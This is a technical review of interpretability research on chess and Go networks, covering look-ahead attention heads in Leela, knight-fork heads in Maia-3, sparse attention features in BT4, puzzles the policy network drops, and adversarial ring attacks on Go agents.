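The dispute matters less for reading attention maps, because information from h4 reaches g6 through a link that a researcher can locate and cut, whether Leela calculates the rook mate or recognises it. But the label on the map would have to be cautious. "This square affects the knight move" is well supported for many puzzles, but whether one can say "the network is considering a rook move to h4" depends on how one settles the dispute.

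### Other patterns, longer lines and competing moves

The split between sacrifices and other puzzles suggested that the network handles different kinds of positions differently. In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) sorted the same puzzles by where the moves land. The label 112, for example, means the first two moves land on the same square and the third on a different one, as in the knight puzzle.

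| Type | What happens | Effect of patching the third target | Most important head |
|---|---|---|---|
| 112 | The opponent takes the piece that just moved, and the player moves elsewhere | Strongest | L12H12 |
| 123 | All three moves land on different squares | Medium | None stands out |
| 122 | The player takes the piece that the opponent just moved | Weakest | None stands out |

Within type 112, the link in L12H12 mattered most when the line ended in checkmate. In longer puzzles without a mate, another head in the same layer, L12H17, mattered more. The knight puzzle, with its sacrifice, capture and mate on another square, is therefore the kind of position in which L12H12 matters most. Someone who studied only such puzzles might think that Leela has a single look-ahead head.

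Cruz also tested longer lines. In many five-move puzzles, patching the fifth move's target square lowered the log odds of the first move. The effect was strongest when the 112 pattern appeared again two moves later, with the opponent taking the piece that made the third move. For the seventh move, the effects were small, and a probe on the trained network predicted the target only slightly better than one on an untrained network. Cruz concludes that this is about the limit of the network's look-ahead.

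Cruz examined every puzzle type with at least 50 puzzles, which reduces the risk of showing only convenient examples. However, the rules for when L12H12 responds came from looking at the results, and Cruz reports several puzzle types that don't fit them. Testing the rules on new puzzles would be fairer.

To study competing moves, Cruz needed puzzles in which Leela favored two first moves, A and B, each with a clear continuation. Only about 600 of more than four million Lichess puzzles met all the conditions. Patching the third target of line B often made first move A more likely, and vice versa. Cruz takes this as evidence that the network considers both lines.

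The network may be considering the lines separately, though, because the probabilities of all moves add up to 1, so lowering one raises the others. Suppose A and B each have 45% and the other moves share 10%. If patching lowers only B's logit by 1, A's probability rises to about 63% although its own logit hasn't changed. So the result shows that information on B's third target supports B. Showing that the network compares the lines would require finding a change in A's own logit.

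L12H12 also connected the squares of the best line in some puzzles where Leela preferred a different first move. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* reports similar look-ahead results for 8,648 puzzles that the network gets wrong. A bright link between two squares therefore doesn't mean the network will choose that move. The link may not even connect two moves in the same line. When Cruz built positions with two possible mates, the head sometimes linked the first target of one mate to the third target of the other.

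### Why these results concern attack

In all of these puzzles, the player to move already has an advantage and is looking for a way to keep it. The important future square, such as h4, is part of that player's plan, whereas a threat depends on a future move by the opponent. If White threatened mate on h4 and it were Black's turn, a comparable experiment would cut the link from h4 to the target square of Black's defence.

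The evidence about opponents' moves is much weaker. Jenner and colleagues found no comparable effect when they patched the target square of the opponent's reply, even in puzzles where that square differed from the target of the first move. They suggest that the replies may have been too obvious, since they had selected puzzles with obvious replies. Another possible reason is that hiding the opponent's best reply from the network doesn't make the player's move look any worse.

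Cruz could read the opponent's second and fourth moves from the tokens with high accuracy, but patching those moves' target squares had no clear effect for any type of puzzle. The network may use this information in a way that patching a single square can't detect, for instance by spreading it over several tokens. Or it may represent the opponent's replies in these puzzles without relying on them much.

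Even for attack, the results apply to a small share of chess positions. Jenner has the impression that the mechanisms are much less common in random positions than in the selected puzzles, and much of Leela's strength comes from good decisions in ordinary positions. The post about the project mentions an attention head that seemed to attend to the opponent's likely moves, which is closer to what a map of threats would need. The researchers never tested it systematically and left it out of the paper.

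## Heads and features that react to attacks in chess networks

In 2026, two research projects directly examined whether parts of a chess network respond to attacks. Litman removed attention heads from Maia-3 and measured how much this changed the scores of knight forks and other moves. Lin and colleagues replaced the heads of Leela's BT4 network with thousands of simpler units, some of which activate when the opponent threatens a check.

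### When a knight fork becomes readable

Maia-3 is the Chessformer that Monroe and colleagues trained on Lichess games to predict the moves of human players of a given rating, including their mistakes. It plays without search and is not an AlphaZero-style agent. Its largest version predicts 57.1% of human moves correctly.

In *fork around and find out part 2 one head does the summing*, Litman studied the smallest version, which has 5 million parameters and eight layers (numbered from 0) with eight heads each. Litman set the network to imitate a player rated 2700 and collected positions from human games in which a knight move attacks the king and queen at once. Such a fork normally wins the queen, because the opponent has to deal with the check first.

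Litman used the logit lens to see how the fork's score develops, feeding the residual stream from each layer straight into the output layer, much as Du had done with Leela Zero. For about 92% of the forks, the logit first rose above a fixed threshold right after the attention step of layer 5.

A fork is usually the best move on the board, so layer 5 might be where the network selects good moves in general. To test this, Litman repeated the measurement for second-best moves and for edited positions in which the same knight move no longer forks anything.

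| Move | Share that first crosses the threshold at layer 5's attention step |
|---|---|
| Fork of king and queen | 92% |
| Same move, enemy queen removed (check only) | 70% |
| Same move, enemy king elsewhere (attack on queen only) | 32% |
| Same move, neither check nor attack on queen | 6% |
| Second-best move | 18% |

Most of the effect remains without the queen, so layer 5 seems to respond more to checks than to forks. These checks weren't always good moves, and only 34% were the network's first choice, yet about 70% crossed the threshold at layer 5. Litman concluded that layer 5 is probably where Maia-3 resolves forcing moves, which the opponent has to answer at once.

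The edited positions also show whether the network treats a fork as more than a check plus an attack on the queen. With each term standing for the knight move's logit, the difference is

extra = fork − check only − queen attack only + neither

This stayed near 0 through most of the network, so a fork's score there is close to the sum of its parts' scores. It reached only about 1.5 at the end.

The logit lens detects information only in a form that the output layer can read. Earlier layers may already represent the fork in some other form, so we can't tell from the 92% when the network first detects it.

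### What removing one head does

Removing the output of head 5 in layer 5 lowered the fork's logit by 2.94 on average across 100 positions. If the other logits stayed the same, this would reduce a probability of 50% to 5%. None of the other heads that Litman removed for comparison lowered the fork's logit by more than 0.14. Without head 5, the fork was no longer the top move in 62 of the 100 positions, compared with at most 11 for any of the other heads.

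The head's map fitted this result. Its smolgen bias follows the knight's move, so when the landing square is the query, the map highlights both the king and the queen. But every test had used a knight move, and Litman warned that head 5 might simply support knight moves rather than detect forks.

The same head was also removed while the network scored other kinds of moves. In the table, a negative number means the head had been raising the move's logit, and a positive number means it had been lowering it. An "empty" attack forces nothing, for instance because the target can just move away.

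| Move | Average change in logit without head 5 |
|---|---|
| Knight forks king and queen | −2.94 |
| Top-ranked knight move, makes a real new attack | −0.67 |
| Top-ranked knight move, attacks nothing new | −0.30 |
| Poor knight move, makes a real new attack | +0.27 |
| Poor knight move, attacks nothing new | +0.78 |
| Knight makes an empty attack on a queen | +0.56 |
| Knight makes an empty attack on a rook | +0.13 |
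| Knight makes an empty attack on a bishop | −0.01 |
| Knight makes an empty attack on a pawn | −0.11 |
| Pawn forks king and queen | +0.10 |

The head does almost nothing for pawn forks, so it can't be a general fork detector. It raises the scores of knight moves that make real threats and lowers the scores of those that achieve nothing. Litman now describes its role as suppressing "aimless" knight moves.

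The fork experiments were sound and showed that the head matters for forks. Because they included only forks, they couldn't show what else the head does. Anyone who removes a head only in positions with a threat could similarly mistake it for one that responds only to threats, even if the effect is large.

The new label also has a weakness, because it depends on Maia-3's own output. A "top-ranked" move is one that Maia-3 ranks first, and a "poor" move is one it gives a probability of 2% or less. If a head raises a move's score for any reason, that move is more likely to be labelled top-ranked, so some of the contrast between good and poor moves may come from the sorting. Using Stockfish's judgement instead would avoid this. The sorting doesn't obviously explain why the head lowers the scores of poor quiet moves almost three times as much as those of poor attacking moves.

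The head's apparent role also depends on whether one measures the size of its effects or how often they occur. Its largest average effect is still its support for forks, but most positions have no fork available and many pointless knight moves.

In one position where a knight's attack on a queen gained time and put the knight on a strong square, removing the head lowered the move's logit by 1.13. For empty attacks on a queen, removing it raised the logit by 0.56 on average. In both cases the queen stands a knight's move from the landing square, so the knight-shaped part of the attention map would highlight it. A reader couldn't tell from this pattern whether the head was raising or lowering the move's score. We also don't know which part of the head causes the difference, because no experiment has separated the effect of the bias from that of the dot product.

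The player to move makes all of these attacks. Nobody has measured what head 5 does when a knight move is the only way to stop an enemy threat, although the same method would work on such positions.

### How the skill setting changes which heads matter

Like Maia-2, Maia-3 takes the players' ratings as an input. Litman varied this input in a larger version with 23 million parameters and 16 heads per layer. At each of 19 ratings from 700 to 2500, Litman removed all 128 heads one at a time and recorded how much a move's logit changed. The average depth of the heads that matter is then

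centre = Σ (layer × size of change) / Σ (size of change)

Suppose that removing either of two heads, one in layer 2 and one in layer 6, changes a fork's logit by 1. The centre, which is the average layer weighted by effect, is then 4. If the layer 6 head's effect grows to 3, the centre moves to (2 × 1 + 6 × 3) / 4 = 5, even though the layer 2 head's effect has not changed.

For forks by pawns, bishops, knights and rooks, the centre moved deeper with every increase in rating. From a rating of 700 to 2500, it moved 0.88 layers for knight forks and 0.52 to 0.55 layers for the others. These figures cover only positions where the fork was the top move at every rating. About 63% of the shift for knight forks happened between 700 and 1200.

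In a separate logit lens measurement, forks approached their final score later when the rating was higher, which agrees with the removal results. Litman notes that one might expect the opposite, since later layers can make more use of a fork that the network detects early.

The shift also occurred for quiet moves, and for blunders that leave a piece to be taken (0.21 to 0.32 layers), so it isn't specific to attacks. Growing confidence in strong moves can't explain it, because the blunders became less likely as the rating rose. Knight forks, however, shifted about half a layer more than the network's best other move in the same positions. The shift was about the same for mate in one and mate in three, so it did not increase with puzzle difficulty.

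Individual heads behaved much as in the invented example. Head 8 in layer 2 had roughly the same effect on forks at every rating. Head 2 in layer 5 and head 12 in layer 7 became four to eight times as influential on knight forks as the rating rose, and at 2500 they accounted for 30% of the total effect.

Litman drew these heads' maps for one position and suggests that head 2 in layer 5 connects valuable pieces with squares from which a knight could fork them. This may be right, but the same kind of reading turned out to be wrong for head 5 in the smaller network. Repeating the tests with pawn forks and empty attacks would test this. Litman drew the maps only at a rating of 2400, so we don't know whether they look different at 700, where the head matters far less. If they look the same, we can't tell from the map how much the head contributes.

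Despite the shift, the network still appears to detect threats at low ratings. Jiao and colleagues trained probes on Maia-2 at the highest rating and applied them unchanged at the lowest, where they were still right about 93% of the time. Litman's removals measure what the network uses rather than what it represents.

### Splitting attention heads into simpler units

Head 5 is hard to label partly because it raises or lowers scores depending on the move. In *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue that a single head in a language model often combines several functions in this way. They also found that about a quarter of the functions they extracted involved more than one head.

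Their remedy is to train thousands of small units that together reproduce the output of an attention layer. Each unit computes attention weights like an ordinary head, but the value it takes from each token is a single number instead of a vector. On a chessboard, the activation of a unit at square i is

zᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ vⱼ

where αᵢⱼ is the unit's attention weight and vⱼ is the number it takes from square j. The unit then adds zᵢ times a fixed vector to the token of square i.

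A researcher can colour the board by the products αᵢⱼvⱼ, which show each square's contribution to the unit rather than only its attention weight. One signed number is enough to describe this contribution because a unit can only push the token forwards or backwards along one line. An ordinary head in BT4 takes 32 numbers from each square and can push the token in many directions. The coloured board doesn't show how much each square contributes to the move, and each square's token also contains information from other squares.

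These units aren't entirely independent. In He and colleagues' standard design, groups of units share the matrices that produce the attention weights, which keeps the number of parameters manageable. Units in the same group therefore have the same attention weights and differ only in what they read and write.

Lin and colleagues trained 16,384 such units for each of BT4's 15 attention layers and called them features. Only the 30 most active count on any one square. They replaced the feed-forward networks in a similar way, with transcoders like those that Monroe and colleagues trained on Maia-3. This doesn't leave a researcher with fewer pictures to look at. With all 30 active on each square, one position has

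15 × 64 × 30 = 28,800

contribution pictures, almost as many as the 30,720 maps of BT4's ordinary heads.

Lin and colleagues select features by their measured effect on a chosen move rather than by eye. They switch off each active feature in turn and record how much the move's probability changes. In their main example, they kept the 200 features with the largest effects, then measured how these affect one another. The result is a diagram of the steps that lead to one move. Diagrams for BT4's top two moves in a position share few features, about 13 if each diagram has 100. An enemy threat is relevant to every move, so it might be among the shared features, but Lin and colleagues didn't sort those by meaning.

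The replacements are approximate. They account for more than 60% of the variation in each layer's output, with the lowest figures for attention in the middle layers. The experiments run the original network and change only the chosen features, so this error doesn't degrade the network's moves. But the features may not capture all of how BT4 handles threats.

### How well the threat labels fit

Lin and colleagues named features by looking at the squares where they were most active. For some features, they then wrote a rule that a program could check. Precision is the share of a feature's active squares that fit the rule, and recall is the share of squares fitting the rule on which the feature is active.

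| What the feature is said to mark | Type | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square where the enemy queen threatens mate in one | Feed-forward | 67.0% | 10.0% |
| Square where an enemy rook or queen could give check | Attention | 98.3% | 39.5% |
| Player's rook or queen that a check will cost | Feed-forward | 71.5% | 11.6% |
| Square near the enemy king where the player's queen could give check | Attention | 83.5% | 33.1% |
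| Square that an enemy rook covers along its rank | Attention | 99.3% | 23.8% |
| Square that the player's bishop can reach (layer 8) | Attention | 98.7% | 85.8% |

The mate-threat feature is active on only a tenth of the squares it should mark, so its absence provides almost no evidence of whether the opponent threatens mate. Lin and colleagues suggest that the network divides such concepts among several narrower features. They could test this by measuring the combined recall of a group of mate-threat features, which should be much higher if they are right. The feature also belongs to a feed-forward network, which processes each square separately, so there is no map of how other squares contribute to it.

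The feature for enemy checks looks far better, but its rule accepts any square from which a rook or queen could give check within two moves, even with two pieces in the way. Many such checks gain nothing and wouldn't count as threats under the pass test. A stricter rule would probably lower the feature's precision.

The choice of features and rules also favours good results. Lin and colleagues selected features they could interpret, wrote the rules by hand after looking at examples, and computed the scores on the training data. They don't report how well the best features of an untrained network would do. (The printed rule for the rook feature mentions a knight, presumably by mistake, since a knight doesn't cover a rank.)

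Three chess players, two of them rated above 2000 and one above 1000, also judged the features on a scale from 1 to 5. Consistency, meaning how well a feature's active squares fit a single pattern, averaged 4.15 for feed-forward features, 3.73 for attention features and 2.05 for the network's ordinary neurons. Attention features scored highest for the complexity of their patterns, at 2.54.

The players saw the attention features without the pictures of contributing squares, to keep the comparison fair, so the ratings don't measure whether the pictures help a reader. Lin and colleagues also chose not to compare their features with ordinary attention maps, so we can't say which are easier to understand.

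### A checkmate that gets 28.8%

Lin and colleagues' main example is the position mentioned earlier, in which a queen on h3, supported by a bishop on d3, can give mate by taking a pawn on h7. BT4 gives this move, Qxh7, a probability of 28.8%. It gives a higher probability, 35.8%, to taking a knight with a pawn (fxg7+), and 26.1% to another queen capture, Qxd7. Such failures are rare, since BT4 solved 99.6% of the mate-in-one puzzles that Lin and colleagues tried.

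They changed several things in the network or on the board to find out what the probability depends on.

| Change | Probability of Qxh7 |
|---|---|
| None | 28.75% |
| Cut the links from d3 to h7 in three attention features | 23.35% |
| Subtract twice those features' output | 0.7% |
| Mark h7 as covered by the enemy rook | 9.32% |
| Switch off the feature that marks White's pawn on g2 | 90.6% |
| Remove the pawn on g2 | 91.7% |

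The three features, in layers 1, 7 and 8, carry the information that the bishop protects h7. Cutting their links lowers the log odds of the mate by only 0.28, whereas Jenner and colleagues counted a drop of 1.5 as large when they cut links in L12H12. Lin and colleagues think that other features carry the same information, which is plausible because the three they found push the token in similar directions.

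Lin and colleagues subtracted twice the features' output to overcome such duplicates, and the mate almost disappeared. Subtracting the output once already removes the features' contribution, so subtracting it twice adds the opposite of that contribution, which BT4 might never do by itself. The 0.7% therefore shows that the policy is sensitive to this information, but not how much it normally relies on the bishop. They also report no comparison with cutting other links into h7.

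The experiment with the rook is more convincing. A black rook on f7 would defend h7 if the knight on g7 weren't in the way, and the feature for enemy rook coverage is correctly active on g7 but not on h7. When Lin and colleagues copied the feature's value from g7 to h7, the log odds of the mate fell by 1.37, and several later features for attacks on h7 dropped to zero. A player would also be less likely to choose the move if the rook defended h7, because the rook could then capture the queen. This is good evidence that the policy takes account of enemy defenders, though here the defender is an obstacle to White's attack and not a threat to White.

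The pawn on g2 plays no part in the mate, so its effect is surprising. The pawn protects White's queen on h3 and shelters the king. Lin and colleagues argue that with the pawn in place, BT4 evaluates White's position as secure and gives too much weight to keeping it secure. They call this "defensive fixation".

If they are right, the policy is responding to a danger that doesn't matter. Qxh7 ends the game, so Black never gets a chance to attack White's king or queen, yet the pawn's defensive role still changes which move the policy prefers. A map that highlighted g2 could then be faithful, since information from that square does affect the move. But a reader who took the highlight to mean that White had to defend against something would misunderstand the position.

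### Whether overrated defence explains the missed mate

The pawn clearly matters to the policy, but the evidence about why is weaker. Lin and colleagues propose that without the pawn, BT4 treats the queen on h3 as unprotected and therefore favours moving it. To test this, they reduced a feature that tends to be more active when the queen is protected. This raised the probability of Qxh7 by 3.6 percentage points, compared with about 62 from switching off the pawn feature.

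They also propose that removing the pawn makes g7 look vulnerable to a check, which counts against fxg7+. Copying the enemy-check feature from g2 to g7 lowered the probability of fxg7+ by 3.2 points, while switching off the pawn feature had lowered it by nearly 35. The two steps they tested reproduce only a small part of that drop.

Qxd7 is another problem for their account. It moves the queen off h3 just as Qxh7 does, so its probability should also have risen when they switched off the pawn feature. Instead, it fell from 26.1% to 0.28%.

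There may be a simpler explanation. If fxg7+ and Qxd7 also win, training on game results may have done little to make the network favour the quickest win. The Hex agent that Lovering and colleagues studied often took longer than necessary in positions it had already won. Without the pawn on g2, White's king is more exposed and the slower wins might fail, leaving the mate as the only safe choice. BT4 would then be evaluating the defence correctly in both positions. Checking all three moves in both positions with a strong engine would help settle this.

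### A knight that stops a mate threat

Lin and colleagues describe another position that comes closer to showing a policy respond to a threat. The opponent's queen and rook threaten mate on h7, and BT4 chooses a knight move that prevents it. Features in the early layers respond to the threat. In layer 13, an attention feature brings to h7 the information that the knight can defend that square. In layer 14, another carries information from h7 to the square where the knight will land.

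L12H12 does something similar in attack, linking the square of a future move to the square of the current one. A picture of the layer 14 feature, with the knight's landing square as the query square, would show a contribution from the threatened square. No other published picture from a game network comes as close to showing both a threat and the policy's response to it.

The evidence so far comes from one position, and people supplied the meaning of each feature. Some features in the diagram affect the knight move when a researcher switches them off, but Lin and colleagues report no experiment that cuts the link from h7 to the landing square. They also don't show what happens on a board where the threat is gone but the same knight move is still possible. The contribution from h7 should shrink on that board if the feature detects that the knight is needed on defence, and stay the same if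 it only records which squares the knight could cover.

The trained features and code are meant to work on any position, so a larger test is feasible. A program could collect positions where a knight move is the only answer to a mate threat, with the threatened square varying between positions. In each one, a researcher could cut the layer 14 feature's link from the threatened square to the knight's landing square. If the layer 14 feature also has low recall, as the mate-threat feature does, there would be positions where BT4 finds the defence while the feature is inactive.

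## Threats and tactics a network detects but does not act on

Attention can bring information about a winning tactic to the right square, but the policy network may still prefer another move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek studied the Leela network from Jenner and colleagues' look-ahead experiments. They read off which move it would choose after each of its 15 layers and found 8,648 such cases, puzzles in which the winning move ranked first after at least one earlier layer but not in the final output.

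### Reading a move off every layer

The ordinary logit lens doesn't suit this network. The network rescales its tokens after every attention and feed-forward step, so tokens from a middle layer aren't in the form the output layer requires. Sandmann and colleagues therefore passed the tokens through the remaining layers but zeroed out everything those layers would have added, keeping only the rescaling.

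They also let these shortened networks play one another. The network that stopped after layer 0, the first layer, had a rating of 609 on the tournament's own scale. The rating stayed near 1,000 from layer 6 to layer 10, then rose to 1,670 after layer 13 and 2,268 after layer 14, the last layer. So the last layer makes the network much stronger in ordinary games, although it also replaces some winning moves with losing ones.

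The puzzles come from a set of about 900,000 on Lichess, with filters much like those of Jenner and colleagues to remove easy ones. The network also had to find the rest of the solution once the first move was played. In one puzzle, Black can force mate by sacrificing the queen on f1. Every other move leaves Black behind by the equivalent of at least four pawns.

| Move | Layer 0 | Layer 5 | Layer 11 | Layer 12 | Layer 13 | Final output |
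|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qxf1+ (forces mate) | 45.7% | 66.5% | 60.3% | 88.3% | 30.6% | 5.8% |
| Qxh2+ (loses) | 23.8% | 23.6% | 23.3% | 3.3% | 3.1% | 0.2% |
| Qc8 (retreats and loses) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 2.4% | 37.0% |

An early layer can give the right answer before the network has solved the puzzle. After layer 0, four queen captures share 98% of the probability in this position, and one of them is the solution. In 98.3% of the 8,648 puzzles, the solution starts with a capture, a check or a sacrifice, so a layer that favours such moves would get many puzzles right. Layer 12 gives better evidence that the network has solved this puzzle, because it keeps the winning capture and nearly drops the others.

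### Look-ahead works, but the move changes

Sandmann and colleagues repeated the original tests to find out whether look-ahead had failed in these puzzles. The results were much the same as for solved puzzles. Cutting the link in head L12H12 from the third move's target square to the first move's lowered the log odds of the winning move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles. In the example above, this cut reduced the probability of Qxf1+ from 5.8% to 1.0%. Probes identified the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on solved puzzles. Probes on untrained networks also did worse on these puzzles, so the third move may just be harder to decode in them.

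Another test shows that attention helped produce the solutions that the network later dropped. The test used 2,068 puzzles in which patching showed look-ahead and the winning move still ranked first after layer 13. Cutting the single link in L12H12 displaced the winning move from first place in 29.9% of them, while cutting the head's other 4,095 weights did so in 9.8%. Cutting the same link in a second head as well raised the figure to 44.4%. In these puzzles, a map of L12H12 could correctly show a link that supports the winning move, but a reader who used it to predict the network's choice would be wrong.

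The winning move ranked first in 43.7% of the 8,648 puzzles after layer 13, and in 63.4% after the attention step of layer 14. After the last feed-forward network, the only remaining step, the figure had to be zero because the researchers had selected puzzles that the network gets wrong. This selection did not determine where the winning move would lose its lead, which could have happened gradually or in an attention step. In most of the puzzles, it happened in the last feed-forward network.

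No attention map could show that last change, because a feed-forward network has no weights between squares to draw, and the model has already computed all 23,040 of its attention maps by this point. If a researcher removed the last feed-forward network, every map would stay the same, but the policy would now choose the winning move in 63.4% of the puzzles.

Maps might still show where some of the information behind the change came from, such as the squares around Black's king, but they can't show how the last step combined that information with the tactic.

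### A preference for safe play

The network often drops a sharp move for a cautious one. To measure this, Sandmann and colleagues used scores from Stockfish 8 for concepts such as king safety and threats. For each layer, they calculated how much the policy's moves would change a concept on average:

preference = Σ (probability of move × change in the concept after the move)

A layer's preference for king safety is the average change in king safety across the possible moves, weighted by the probability the layer gives each one. For example, if a layer gives 70% to a move that raises king safety by 20 points and 30% to one that lowers it by 10, its preference is 0.7 × 20 − 0.3 × 10 = 11. Over 10,000 positions from games between engines, the early and middle layers favoured moves that create threats and expose the enemy king. The late layers increasingly favoured moves that protect the player's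 own king and reduce the opponent's threats.

The researchers then tried to weaken this preference in the network. They calculated which change to the tokens would make the final policy favor reducing enemy threats more strongly, and shifted all 64 tokens in the opposite direction after layer 13. They chose the size of the shift using a general set of 10,000 puzzles, where it raised the share solved from 88.6% to 92.5%. On the forgotten puzzles outside that set, the shift recovered 71.7%. Shifts in random directions helped far less.

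Reducing the preference therefore often brings the winning move back. This is weaker evidence that the preference caused the original failure, because puzzles reward sharp moves and the push makes the network play more sharply overall. With the push, the network solved 62.4% of the forgotten puzzles in the general set, but also 34.4% of those that no layer had solved. These percentages imply that no layer had ranked the winning move first in nearly half of the 519 newly solved puzzles. The push also made the network fail 129 puzzles it had solved before.

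The network may also favour quiet moves whether or not they are safer. It replaced the solution with a quiet move in 68.3% of the forgotten puzzles. Sandmann and colleagues found that concepts more closely tied to captures, checks and other types of move tended to work better for steering. Three of the four safety concepts worked better than these ties would predict, but the player's own king safety was only slightly above the prediction. So safety seems to matter in its own right, though a preference for quiet moves may explain part of the effect. The researchers don't know how the network implements either preference.

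### Missed attacks and missed defences

These failures are mainly missed attacks by the player to move, but one of the published puzzles also contains a threat against that player. White can give up a rook with check and then win Black's queen. If White makes an unrelated pawn move instead, Black has a forced mate, which counts as a threat under the pass test.

After layer 10, the network assigns 82.7% probability to the rook sacrifice and 0.3% to a king move, Kf1. In the final output, the sacrifice has 31.6% and Kf1 has 53.0%. Both moves prevent the forced mate, but the sacrifice does so by removing the black queen, while Kf1 leaves White losing by about two and a half pawns. The network therefore responds to the threat but prefers the worse move. An attention map that highlighted the black queen would be consistent with either move.

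The last feed-forward network comes after every attention map, so it could also push a necessary defence out of first place. The explanation about safe play is harder to apply to missed defences. If the late layers overrate defence, they should usually promote a defensive move, and weakening that preference should make the network miss more threats. Researchers could test this by applying the same intervention in positions where a quiet move is the only defence, and by checking how many of the 129 newly failed puzzles required such a move.

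Jiao and colleagues found more direct evidence of missed defences in Maia-2, where they read threats from the network at player ratings for which it predicts blunders. But Maia-2 learned to reproduce human mistakes, while this Leela network learned from the results of search.

### A Go agent that can see the whole board

Strong Go agents can lose whole games by missing a defence, as when KataGo fails to save its surrounded rings. KataGo's developer suggested that convolution might be the cause, because it could lead the network to judge whether a group is safe by a local rule that fails on large rings. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2025) tested this idea by replacing KataGo's convolutional layers with a vision transformer.

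Their network has 16 layers, and each token represents a two-by-two patch of points. The agent learned from its own games, without using games played by people or convolutional agents. With 32,768 search visits per move, it played at about the level of the best human players and won two of three games against professionals.

It was still vulnerable to the ring attack:

| Attacking program | Agent's visits per move | Games the agent lost |
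|---|---|---|
| Original program, trained against KataGo | 512 | 2.5% |
| Same program after retraining against this agent | 65,536 | 78% |

The original program loses to human amateurs, so even a 2.5% win rate is surprising. The retrained program also beat a convolutional agent the researchers had trained for comparison, so it wasn't exploiting a weakness specific to attention. One of the researchers, a Go expert, beat the transformer agent with a ring attack without computer help.

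The longer 2024 version of *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* reports in its appendices that the agent was also highly vulnerable on 13×13 boards, where a ring is easier to follow with 16 layers than a long one on a 19×19 board. The researchers also built an 11×11 position where Black is winning but the agent, with 512 visits, gave White a 79.9% chance. When they swapped one stone to break the ring, the estimate fell to 1.7%. This suggests that the ring itself causes the error, even on a board where information doesn't have far to travel.

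A network that can connect distant points in one layer won't necessarily recognise a group in danger, though this ability may help somewhat. At a given playing strength, the transformer agent seemed slightly less vulnerable than the convolutional one. ResTNet's lower loss rate against surrounded groups also suggests some benefit, but Ju and colleagues didn't retrain the attacking program against their network.

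Another weakness the transformer agent shared with early versions of KataGo was misplaying a difficult opening sequence called the Flying Dagger. This was a large part of why the agent lost its one game against a professional. KataGo's developers had corrected the weakness by adding positions from the sequence to training, but the transformer agent was never trained on them. For this weakness, the training positions seem to have mattered more than the choice between attention and convolution.

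An earlier experiment on KataGo suggests that Tseng and colleagues may go too far when they write that strong Go agents fail to represent rings at all. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, compared KataGo's internal values on a board with a ring and a board without one, which differed by a single stone. A few channels in layer 26 differed sharply. Training against the attack changed the same channels in a similar way, so they are probably involved in the weakness. The network may register something about the ring without using it to judge the group correctly. The same comparison could be run on the transformer agent to check whether any attention weights change when the ring breaks.

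A network may also answer one threat and miss a larger one. After nine rounds of training against ring attacks, a convolutional version of KataGo still lost 81% of its games at 512 visits to a new attacking program. That program surrounds KataGo's ring of stones and then threatens to split two pairs of stones in it. KataGo connects them and loses the whole ring on the next move, when it should have captured some of the attacker's stones instead. If an attention map for KataGo's reply highlighted the threatened connection, it might correctly show the threat KataGo answered, but not the one that decided the game.

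### When search overrules the policy

The chess results so far concern the policy network alone. Leela normally uses search too, and with enough search, it solves nearly all of the forgotten puzzles. Sandmann and colleagues limited how many positions the engine could examine and recorded how often it played the winning move. They also tested a version whose policy came from layer 13.

| Positions allowed | 1 | 8 | 32 | 128 | 800 | 2,048 |
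|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal policy | 0.0% | 53.7% | 78.3% | 92.0% | 97.8% | 99.1% |
| Policy read after layer 13 | 43.7% | 75.3% | 86.4% | 94.8% | 98.6% | 99.3% |

These puzzles take more search to solve with the last layer than without it. On puzzles that the network already solves by itself, the last layer helps only when there is very little search. On those puzzles, the layer 13 policy finds 76.7% of the winning moves with a search of one position and 98.6% with a search of eight.

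At each step, Leela's search follows the move with the highest value of

Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

Q is the average value found so far below the move, and P is the probability from the policy network. N is the number of visits to all moves in the position, n is the number to this move, and c sets how much the search explores. In the queen sacrifice puzzle, the retreat Qc8 has a P of 37% and the sacrifice has 5.8%. After six visits to the retreat, its P / (1 + n) is 0.37 / 7, or about 0.053, which is already less than the 0.058 of the untried sacrifice. A low probability therefore delays a move but doesn't rule it out. (Leela also adjusts the probabilities and the starting value of untried moves, so the real order can differ.)

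The value network gives Black a 1.4% chance of winning in the puzzle position and 99.8% once the search tries the sacrifice. Across all the forgotten puzzles, the average rises from 21.6% before the winning move to 75.6% after it. The engine finds the move largely because its network evaluates the resulting position well.

An attention map of the starting position can't show this evaluation. It may help explain why the policy gave the sacrifice a probability of 5.8%, but the engine plays the move because of what the network computes one move later.

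A defence can depend even more on positions further down the search tree. When the search finds that a move allows mate in one, Leela scores the checkmate by the rules of chess without running the network, so the checkmate position that reveals the threat has no attention maps. The agent can respond to a threat that its network did not detect in the position where the search began.

The network learns to copy search results, so Sandmann and colleagues tested whether bad search results could explain the policy's mistakes. They ran the search used in Leela's training on the forgotten puzzles, and it gave the winning move 93.1% of its visits on average. Training on these positions would therefore have taught the network the right move. The positions probably never came up in training, and the network may have applied a preference that works well in ordinary games to positions where it doesn't.

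Search can't correct the agent if its evaluations of later positions are also wrong. In games against the ring attack, KataGo often gave itself more than a 99% chance of winning until one move before the capture. Wang and colleagues found that the original KataGo lost 72% of games even with 10 million visits per move, a search that can take over an hour on a powerful home computer. A ring may be doomed many moves before its capture, so the search has to look that far ahead or rely on wrong value estimates. More search helps in some positions. In the 11×11 example, the transformer agent's estimate for White fell from 79.9% to 6.5% when it used 2,048 visits instead of 512.

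### Explaining the whole agent

Explaining a move chosen by search requires a record of the search as well as the policy's probabilities. In *Towards Explaining Monte-Carlo Tree Search by Using Its Enhancements*, Kowalski, Winands and colleagues (2025) treat this as a separate field, Explainable Search, and argue that common additions to the search procedure produce data that can improve explanations without game-specific knowledge. In *Toward Template-Free Explainability for Monte Carlo Tree Search*, Lu, Bahavarnia and colleagues (2026) had language models answer questions about a search using its visit counts, value estimates and risk information. If the recorded tree lacks the evidence for an answer, their system extends the tree before answering.

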